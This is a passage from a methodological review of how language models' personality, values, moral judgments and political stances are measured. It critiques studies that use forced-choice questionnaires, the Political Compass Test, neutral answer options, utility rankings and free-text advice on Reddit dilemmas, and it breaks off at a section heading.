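Meyer and colleagues partly answer this question for personality. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. If the models had shared a strong trait, their estimates would have clustered to one side. But a model that ignores the items also gets a midpoint estimate. If it always answers 4, for instance, its trait estimate is 3 and its bias is 1. Half of the models they tested also had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the clustering is weak evidence about the most capable models.

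They also argue that training models to give socially desirable answers would show up as trait variance, which was small. This is true only if some models give more desirable answers than others. If all developers train their models to seem equally agreeable, the average score will rise without any increase in variance.

Models do agree a lot in other tasks. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how positive a word is. They split the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, each model's particular view of a word, and noise. Agreement was the largest of the three systematic parts, at 32.1% on average, and the particular views accounted for 16.9%. The morality scale stood out for its substantial general lean, but on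 that scale models rated how strongly they related a word to morality or rules, not whether anything was right or wrong.

Most models chose the commonsense action in MoralChoice's clear-cut scenarios, so they probably share many moral answers. If so, a ranking of models by their care scores might mostly reflect bias toward one end of the scale, while the finding that they all put care above purity could still be sound. To find out, researchers would need to report a trait estimate and a bias estimate for each model, as well as the share of variation between models.

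### Ratings against the probability of realistic replies

An unbiased score could still be a poor guide to what a model tells its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open-weight models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They gave the models long and short questionnaires on ten basic values and on the same five personality traits. They printed each scale in both directions and averaged the results to reduce the effect of option order.

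For comparison, they used 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires. A reply counted towards benevolence, for example, if the correlation between its similarity ratings and people's benevolence scores was above 0.3 or below -0.3. A model's benevolence score was the average log-probability it gave to those replies.

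Song and colleagues then ranked the values and traits by each method. These are the average rank correlations:

| Comparison | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The averages combine models with very different results. On values, the correlation between the long questionnaire and the replies was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen3 30B.

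The reply scores also have problems. The printed formula does not adjust for length, so a value may rank low because its replies are long. Nor does it reverse the scoring of replies that correlate negatively with a value, as is done for reverse-keyed questionnaire items. Unless the code handles this, a reply that appeals to unkind people would raise a model's benevolence score. The low correlations between the two methods may therefore reflect flaws in the reply scores as well as in the questionnaires. The short questionnaires are also abridged versions of the long ones, so some of the agreement in the first row is automatic.

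Song and colleagues also checked whether items measuring the same thing received similar scores. On the long values questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, against 23% by chance. For the replies, it explained about 4%, no better than chance. But even human ratings of the same replies showed only a weak pattern (8.4%, against 2.3% by chance), so the replies would probably not have shown as strong a pattern as the questionnaire in any case.

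### Items that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues' explanation is that the wording of questionnaire items reveals which trait they measure. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, and a model can give all such items a similar, socially desirable rating. A model has no such cue when it replies to a question about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

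Researchers asked the models whether each item measured a given value or trait. The average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the four questionnaires and was 0.09 for the replies.

They then rewrote the 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make them less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant. Agreement with the reply scores rose on both. This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models' personality answers look more consistent, and weaker evidence that it does the same for their values answers. The rewriting was only partly successful, since models could still often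 identify what the new items measured.

This dependence on what an item measures can be reconciled with Meyer and colleagues' finding that ratings mostly reflect bias. They compared different models on the same trait, while Song and colleagues compared different values and traits within the same model, where a constant bias largely cancels out. Song and colleagues also found that the models' questionnaire profiles generally favoured benevolence and agreeableness over power and neuroticism. When models have such similar profiles, bias can dominate the differences between them even though their answers depend on content.

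The MFQ's items are at least as easy to recognise. "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" and "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" leave little doubt about which foundation they measure. A model could rate the care items consistently high because it recognises the subject, but its advice might not show the same concern for care.

Jung and colleagues' results point to the same conclusion. They compared models' MFQ scores with the models' advice on realistic dilemmas and found weak positive or negative correlations. But those correlations also depend on differences between models, so they could be weak partly because the models gave similar advice.

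## The Political Compass Test with and without a forced answer

A questionnaire score requires an answer to every item, but models often decline to give an opinion or say that it depends. Many researchers therefore press the model to choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how this pressure affects models' answers to the Political Compass Test. They used models from 2023, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the practice is still common.

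The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Some are openly moral, such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Like Part 2 of the MFQ, the PCT has no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

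Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the PCT to language models. In ten of them, the researchers told the models to pick one of the four options. Some described this as a way to bring out a model's inherent biases. In one of these papers, Rozado repeated a question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and recorded a randomly chosen option if it never did.

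### Valid answers with and without pressure

In the first experiment, Röttger and colleagues showed ten models each proposition and its four options, but did not tell them to choose. A reply was valid if it picked exactly one option. In the second experiment, they added one of four instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The next also told the model it had to pick an option, the third added "or I will lose my job", and the last added that the user's grandmother would die.

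| Model | Valid answers without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% under every instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most under the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with the two plain instructions, but not with the threats |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0 and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% |
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0 | Almost none |

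Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies from the first experiment, ten from each model. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, usually with a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Six replies were refusals, 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Coding the free text could have recorded which side the one-sided replies favored. Presenting both sides could also be a reasonable answer, but the PCT has no option for it.

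Röttger and colleagues conclude that models' answers change depending on how researchers force them to answer. The figures from these two experiments support a narrower claim, because they are counts of valid answers and don't show whether a model picked the same option with and without pressure.

### Small rewordings

The third experiment used the two models that gave the most valid answers under pressure, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later version of GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues kept the threat about the job and worded the opening question in ten ways. When they asked how Mistral "perceived" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved further left, from −3.6 to −6.0, and its social score became less libertarian, moving from −5.2 to −3.5. Between two other wordings, GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4.

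Each of these moves covers about three points on a chart whose axes run from −10 to 10. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump where the test's website placed them before the 2020 election. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

Changing a few answers can move a model's score substantially. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a 2026 study of political bias in language models, reconstructed the test's unpublished weights. Switching an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic item, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social item. Mistral's economic shift of 2.4 points could therefore come from changed answers to about three propositions.

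The number of contradictory answers is easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some wordings of the prompt and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view".

Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, by asking about each political dispute in three wordings. Every model changed sides at least once, and Mistral did so in 11 cases.

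### Writing instead of choosing

For the fourth experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked the same two models to write or say something about each proposition. The ten prompts included a personal blog, a newspaper commentary and a question from a reporter in the street. GPT-4 classified each reply as agreement, disagreement or neither. The researchers checked some of these labels for each model, and at least 99% matched human labels.

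On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed in most of the writing tasks. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. On one proposition, Mistral agreed under all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed in all ten writing tasks. A researcher who had only reworded the multiple-choice question would have found that answer fully consistent.

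The writing prompts also told the models to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The experiment therefore compares two forced formats and does not show what the models would have written if allowed to stay neutral. The prompts also put the model in the position of someone expected to have a view, such as a podcast guest, which may have contributed to the reversals along with the missing options.

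### Why every reversal went the same way

All 42 reversals went from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the written replies. If the two formats had just produced different random errors, some should have gone the other way. The multiple-choice format may have pulled the models toward "agree", or the writing tasks may have pulled them toward disagreement. Of the 200 written replies that the researchers labelled by hand, 158 disagreed with the proposition and 32 agreed.

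The content of the propositions may also matter, because many are sweeping, such as "All authority should be questioned". A model that chooses "agree" from a list might bring up exceptions and reject the same statement when it has to write several paragraphs.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test each proposition alongside its opposite, as with reverse-keyed items. One of the 12 earlier papers came close to doing this with GPT-3.5, which appeared much more centrist on a negated version of the PCT than on the original. A pull toward one answer would have this effect, but the researchers ran the negated version only once.

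A general tendency to agree or disagree also makes the political results harder to interpret. Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian than the forced choices. Their percentages are consistent with 4 of 6 changed economic answers moving right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral, which could easily be chance. The social shift is larger, with 11 of 13 and 9 of 13 changed answers becoming more libertarian. But most of the test's social propositions express the authoritarian view, such as "The most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline", so a model that disagreed more often with everything would look more libertarian without any change in its politics.

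### Does pressure create the opinion?

A forced format could create an opinion in two ways. It might make the model answer when it otherwise would not, or it might change the answer the model would have given anyway.

GPT-3.5 is a clear example of how pressure can produce answers that a model doesn't otherwise give. Its later version gave one valid answer without pressure and 61 when the prompt mentioned the user's job, so at least 60 of those answers appeared only under pressure. Mistral v0.1 is a better example of how the answer format can change a model's position. It gave 47 valid answers without pressure, so forcing added only 15, but on 23 propositions its position depended on whether it chose an option or wrote a text.

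Answers that a model gives only when forced can still be consistent. On 39 propositions, GPT-3.5 never switched sides across the ten wordings. Random choices would have produced ten matching answers on only about one proposition in 500. Some of this consistency could come from a tendency to agree with propositions, but the forced answers were clearly not random. They are evidence of which way the model leans when it has to choose, but not of what it would tell a user who asked its opinion.

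The difference matters because some researchers assume that a higher response rate makes the measurement better. *POW* (2025) put the PCT to 27 models using an indirect method and argued that fewer refusals lead to more accurate estimates of the models' positions. This follows only if a model that declines to answer has a position. Didenko and colleagues cite a spot check from CDEval, a test of cultural values with two options per question. Five of GPT-4's six free-text replies favoured neither option, though a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six.

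### Evidence that the formats agree

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 write questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, and collected about 8,000 in four languages, including translations. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options with the arguments the models wrote about the same questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent between the two formats.

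This conflicts less with Röttger and colleagues' results than it seems to, because a model could reverse many answers and still look consistent on average. Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that is 0 for identical answers and about 0.46 for a complete switch from support to opposition. Suppose a model switched completely on 31% of questions, the share GPT-3.5 reversed on the PCT, and gave identical answers to the rest. Its average would be only about 0.14, compared with 0.29 for people answering several related questions about one topic.

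The open-ended prompt also differed in that it did not demand a stance. It read "give me arguments about the following question". Llama 3 then judged which of the possible answers the text favoured. The model that wrote the text did not have to take a side, but Llama 3 still had to choose one for it.

When Moore and colleagues compared answers to related questions on one topic, most models were somewhat more consistent in multiple choice than in open-ended answers. Consistency also varied by topic. Llama 3's multiple-choice answers about women's rights agreed almost perfectly, but its answers about euthanasia had an inconsistency score of about 0.4, close to the maximum. A model with good average consistency can therefore still give unstable answers to the kind of moral question a researcher wants to ask.

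In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) also argue against closed options, but by comparing models' answers with people's. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The models answered ten World Values Survey questions in four formats: the original scale, the reversed scale, free text with a demand for a clear stance, and free text with the words "Feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o converted the free text to points on the scale. The alignment score measures how closely the answers matched the country's survey results, and 100 is an exact match.

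Kabir and colleagues conclude that alignment is generally stronger without closed options, with Bangladesh as a partial exception. Averaging their English-language scores across the five models gives a more mixed picture:

| Country | Original scale | Reversed scale | Free text, clear stance | Free text, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69.2 | 70.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Bangladesh | 72.8 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 71.6 |
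| United States | 58.6 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 66.8 |

Free text had a clear advantage only for the United States. For Germany, demanding a stance produced less accurate answers than using the original scale. The Bengali results are harder to use because they seem to contain a copying error. For all five models, the last three Bengali scores for Bangladesh are identical to the first three English ones.

The free-text questions also asked something slightly different. "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" became the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable", and a person who would answer the first with 8 out of 10 might reject the second. As in Ahnert and colleagues' study, the score measures only how well a model predicts other people's answers.

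The non-answers are more useful here because they show a difference between the personas that the closed formats hid by always producing a number. About 5% to 7% of the free-text replies for Germany and the United States fitted no point on the scale, often because the model called belief in God or abortion a private matter. None of the replies for Bangladesh did this.

### Both formats on newer models

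*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text, and three of the ten also scored the free-text answers. For the seven open-weight models, the scale answers and the free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases.

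Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked 200 of the written replies, the combined model scores fell on the same side as the human ones only 80.5% of the time. Even so, using the five-point scale to predict which side these models would take in writing would often give the wrong answer.

Which format was steadier depended on what changed in the prompt. Swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the question the same reversed the open-weight models' positions in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of written ones. A slanted premise, such as a remark about pressure on public services, usually affected written answers more than multiple-choice ones. The models also differed widely. Changing the terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers in 20.9% of pairs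 and Claude Haiku 5.5's in less than 1%.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models' reactions to politicians' social media posts with five multiple-choice prompts and two open-ended ones. In pilot tests, asking directly did not always produce a clear stance, so the researchers had the model identify the post's position before giving its own. This helps when the post is confusing, but it also steers the model toward taking a side.

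### Asking again after a model declines

Researchers also press models to answer in moral studies. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 moral scenarios that people had answered in earlier studies to ChatGPT and Claude. Sometimes a model replied that it had no moral preferences, so the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose from the available options and recorded that choice.

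This makes sense for a comparison with people who all had to answer, but the results tables do not mark which answers needed a follow-up. For example, ChatGPT gave a rating of 1 out of 7, or "not at all moral", to a doctor taking organs from a comatose patient to save five others, and the tables do not show whether it first declined to answer. The follow-up may also have influenced the choice, since it implied that the first reply was not good enough. Recording both replies would have taken little extra work and would have separated immediate answers from those given after a follow-up.

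### Local claims

Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models in situations that resemble real use, check whether small changes alter the results, and make local claims instead of global ones. For example, a researcher could report that GPT-3.5 disagreed with most of these propositions when it had to write about them and take a side, instead of claiming that it is a left-wing libertarian. They recommend local claims for open-ended tests too, because the choice of writing task also changed the answers. Mistral switched sides on 10 propositions depending on the task, and GPT-3.5 did so on 13.

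Forced formats remain attractive because they require few resources. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used the PCT to study how 200,000 invented personas changed the answers of seven models. The researchers collected more than 260 million responses and considered free text impractical at that scale. The format is easier to defend for this purpose because they mainly compared scores from the same test, where a constant bias toward one option would partly cancel out. They also limit their conclusions to this structured format.

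*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) is closer to what Röttger and colleagues recommend. It asked six models for writing help on issues in the 2026 Swedish election, sorted the texts into five positions, including a neutral one, and counted refusals separately. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. GPT's was 0.2%, whereas GPT-4 had given almost no valid answers on the PCT. The models and tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a model that will not state an opinion may still readily write about a political issue, and users are exposed to the slant of that text.

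## Adding a neutral or "it depends" answer

Researchers can avoid forcing a choice between fixed options by adding an answer such as "no preference" or "it depends". In one case, this eliminated a worrying result. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, the model chose that answer for every pair of countries.

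### How pairs of choices become a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or having an asteroid devastate the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Each prompt showed two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". They sampled ten replies with the outcomes in each order and recorded the share of the 20 replies that favoured each outcome. They used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs to build the ranking.

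They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard tool for turning comparisons into a scale. It treats the appeal (utility) of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns a distance into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. The software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. If three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the top outcome should beat the middle one in 84% of replies and the bottom one in 98%.

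This procedure returns a ranking even for a model that answers at random, so the ranking is evidence only to the extent that it predicts choices the researchers left out of the fit. GPT-4o's ranking predicted 92.0% of them, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that picked A or B by chance. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, were also rare, at under 1% in the largest models. But most random pairs from such a varied list are easy, such as a kayak and an asteroid, and a model can choose consistently between those without having a settled view about French and German lives.

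For the comparison between countries, each outcome was a number of lives, N, in one country. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. If both countries have the same slope a, then

American lives per Japanese life = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) ÷ a)

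A rate of ten can therefore reflect a strong preference or a weak one. With a slope of 1 and the variances above, the model would pick the Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. With a slope of 0.25, it would do so only 72% of the time, but the rate would still be ten because the model hardly responds to the number of lives.

### The same question with a midpoint

Khan and colleagues used the same 11 countries and the same temperature, 1.0. They offered GPT-4o two options, each of which was to save the life of a person from a named country, and asked for a rating. One version of the scale had five points and the other left out the midpoint:

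| Scale | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Strongly or somewhat prefer A, no preference, somewhat or strongly prefer B | "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored 0.50 |
| Four points | The same without "no preference" | Unequal scores that formed a hierarchy |

They tested every pair in both directions, three times each, and averaged each country's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they tested both directions, a constant bias toward Option A can't explain the hierarchy, but chance could explain part of it. If GPT-4o's choices between the two "somewhat" answers had been random, the highest and lowest of the 11 scores would typically have differed by about 0.07.

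Khan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the way a question is asked largely creates the preference. Their two scales differed only in the midpoint, so that comparison is well controlled. The comparison with Mazeika and colleagues is less controlled, because the retest always set one life against one life, used ratings instead of exchange rates, and covered a single model. Khan and colleagues also don't report a measure of how closely their hierarchy matches the original one.

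A midpoint does not always make this much difference. In another experiment, five models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposed cultural values. Average ratings differed only slightly between four-, five- and six-point scales, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 between scales. Models may choose "no preference" unusually often when the alternative is to rank human lives by nationality.

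### How often models choose a neutral answer

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the option of a neutral answer and measured how this affected the agreement between their stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference was a choice between two of 16 abstract values, such as privacy and creativity. A revealed preference was a choice between two actions in a detailed dilemma, so it was still an answer to a prompt rather than something the model had done.

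When models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did.

Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values twice, once from the stated answers and once from the dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. They left neutral answers out of both rankings. An invented example shows how this can change the stated one. Each value meets the other 15 once, and the model has a clear preference in five of those comparisons and none in the other ten:

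| Value | Clear comparisons won | Toss-ups won when forced | Win rate when forced | Win rate without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Creativity | 1 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The forced ranking puts creativity first because of the toss-ups. The other ranking uses only the comparisons in which the model volunteered a preference.

In the experiment, allowing neutral stated answers raised the correlation for most models, as long as the dilemmas still forced a choice. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models showed greater agreement between the two formats when stated answers could be neutral (a correlation of 0.58), but not when both formats forced a choice (−0.2, not statistically significant).

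When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few decisive answers remained to rank the values reliably, so the drop does not show that those models acted against their stated values. The same problem can affect the stated ranking. Connecting all 16 values takes at least 15 decisive comparisons, and a model that is neutral on 90% of the 120 possible pairs gives only 12. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

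### A created preference or an easy exit

Survey researchers have argued about neutral answers for decades. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) argued that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers are close to random. He used interviews with people who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people who changed sides between the first two interviews were guessing, their second answer should not help predict their third. On a question about power and housing, the answers matched this prediction almost perfectly.

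In GPT-4o's case, the argument is that the model has no preference between nationalities and the four-point scale makes it appear to have one. But pure guessing would give every country a score close to 0.50, so a hierarchy larger than chance would produce needs a systematic cause, such as an association with a country's name that has nothing to do with the value of a life.

The opposing view is that a neutral option lets people avoid the work of forming an answer. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most attracted to "no opinion". They concluded that offering it loses real opinions without improving the quality of the remaining answers. On this view, GPT-4o has a weak but real leaning, and the midpoint hides it.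 Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that asking the model outright may produce a denial of any preference between countries.

More recent evidence on people supports a compromise. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and offered half of them a "don't know" option. Where the option changed estimated support, it generally did so by one to three percentage points. The effect was largest on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. People who were offered the option but did not use it were more confident in their answers.

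Training is a more likely reason than boredom for a language model to pick the midpoint, since models don't get bored. If developers reward even-handed answers, a model may choose "no preference" whenever it is available, regardless of what it would choose without that option. A consistent refusal to rank lives by nationality could also be considered a value in its own right, and arguably the one that matters most to users.

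*Mind the Gap* offers some evidence that forced choices reflect a real leaning. If forced choices in the dilemmas were only noise, they would not have agreed better with the stated preferences that models volunteered. This evidence is limited because the clearest example, Llama 3.1 405B, comes from a family that mostly chose a side in the dilemmas even when it could stay neutral.

### Testing the forced answers

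The best place to look for a hidden leaning is among the pairs that a model calls equal when a neutral answer is allowed. Researchers can remove that answer and make the model choose within each pair, many times and in both orders. A real leaning should favour the same outcome in both orders, recur across samples, and fit into a consistent ranking with the model's other choices.

Mazeika and colleagues partly did this. Their rankings stayed similar when they changed the labels, the wording or the language, though a varied set of outcomes makes this easier for the same reason as before. They also argue that a model can express indifference in a forced choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, which they interpret as a learned way of expressing a tie. Averaging over the two orders records such a pair as 50–50 and makes the fitted ranking more accurate.

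That improvement could also come from a constant pull toward "A", so it does not show that the model was expressing anything. Either way, a hierarchy of countries that remains after averaging needs another explanation.

### Do moral choices form an order?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether forced moral choices are transitive. Choices are transitive if a model that judges x worse than y, and y worse than z, also judges x worse than z. The researchers used one-sentence vignettes from the collection Kirgis used, each describing a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The model had to say which of two situations was morally worse, replying with only a number.

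The seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues built six sets of vignettes, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They used the first-token readout, with reasoning switched off, and compared each set with three standards:

- A single order, in which the model favours the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair.
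- A decisive single order, which raises that threshold to 0.9.
- A mixture of orders, in which the model may use different rankings at different times, but each of them is transitive.

A model's answers can fail the mixture standard even when its favoured choices fit a single order. If the model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking in the mixture must also rank x as worse than z. Judging x worse than z with a probability of only 0.5 therefore fails the mixture standard, although it meets the single-order one.

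| Model | Single order | Decisive single order | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable these orders are, but the choices were far from random. The models' choices fitted a single order in 60% of sets, whereas random choices would do so in only 0.24%, the share of possible patterns of 21 choices that are transitive. DeepSeek's results look most like a weak leaning, since they often fitted an order but never decisively.

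Reversing the order of the vignettes in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. This is a strict test, because one swap between two nearly tied principles counts as a change, but some changes were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical care first and loyalty last. With the vignettes in the other order, it ranked emotional care first and physical care sixth. Both rankings were perfectly transitive, but they disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs, which means that the model favoured the same position both times in those pairs.

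Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the single-order and the mixture standards. Their rankings were almost identical, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Gemini met the mixture standard on average, although none of its individual sets did. Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact.

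That may be too harsh, because averaging over the two orders also cancels position bias and could reveal an underlying leaning. But their average is taken over six different sets of vignettes as well as the two orders. Averaging only the two orders within each set would show more clearly whether a leaning remains. The shared ranking may also reflect severity, since people had rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation in every set.

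### Why a consistent ranking is not enough

Failing these tests is good evidence against a settled preference, but passing them is weaker evidence for one. A model that always chose the country with the longer name would give the same answer in every sample and for every order of the options. Its choices would form a perfect ranking but would not show how it values lives.

The wording of Mazeika and colleagues' prompt could cause a less obvious version of this. It describes the outcomes as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model prefers. As they acknowledge, each model is free to assume its own starting point. If a model takes a report of lives saved in Nigeria to imply something different about the world than the same report from the United States, it could consistently rank one above the other while valuing people in both countries equally.

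Reordering the options or drawing more samples would not reveal this, because the assumption stays the same each time. Researchers would have to change the question, for example by stating that everyone in both groups will otherwise die and that nothing else differs. If the hierarchy disappeared, the original wording had probably produced it. If it remained after several such changes, a real leaning would be more plausible, though the model might still choose "no preference" whenever that option was available.

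## Verdict labels against free advice on everyday dilemmas

Instead of offering a list of answers, researchers can let the model reply as it would to someone asking for advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much this changes moral judgments, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models often changed their verdict when the format changed, and they blamed the narrator much less often in free advice. The size of the effect is less certain, because a second model coded the advice and the sample had an unusually large share of hard cases.

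### Five verdicts and four formats

The forum has five verdicts. Four of them combine the answers to two questions:

| | Others at fault | Others not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault | "Everyone at fault" | "Narrator at fault" |
| Narrator not at fault | "Others at fault" | "No one at fault" |

The fifth is for posts that leave out something important. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all at temperature 0.4, in four formats:

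- Verdict first: the prompt defines the five labels and asks for one of them, followed by a one-paragraph explanation.
- Explanation first: the paragraph comes before the label.
- System prompt: the instructions move to a separate block of text that developers place ahead of the user's message. The label comes first again.
- Free advice: the model sees only the post, and GPT-4.1-mini then codes its reply as one of the five verdicts.

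They describe the system-prompt instructions as identical to the verdict-first ones, but the printed versions differ slightly. The system prompt has shorter definitions and specifies a JSON record for the answer, so this format changes more than the position of the instructions.

### How much verdicts vary anyway

Each model first judged every post three times in the verdict-first format. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, averaging 8.3% across the four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then made small edits to the posts, such as changing the weather or removing a background sentence. After these edits, 7.5% of verdicts differed from the most common of the three original verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is largely within the noise.

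The two percentages measure different things, however. The first counts a case if any of three runs differs from the others, which is more likely than a single new run differing from the majority. If a case has two plausible verdicts, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then

P(three runs not all the same) = 3p(1 − p)

P(new run differs from the majority of three) = p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p))

The second probability is between one third and two thirds of the first. Asking the same question again would therefore have changed roughly 3% to 6% of verdicts, so the small edits probably had a slight effect of their own. GPT-4.1 is the clearest example, since the edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

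Retelling the post in neutral language, either in the first person or as a story about "the main person", changed 24.3% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the narrative perspective. But the prompts for these versions also used different labels, such as "At_Fault" instead of "You're the Asshole", and a model may be more likely to choose the politer label.

### Changing the format

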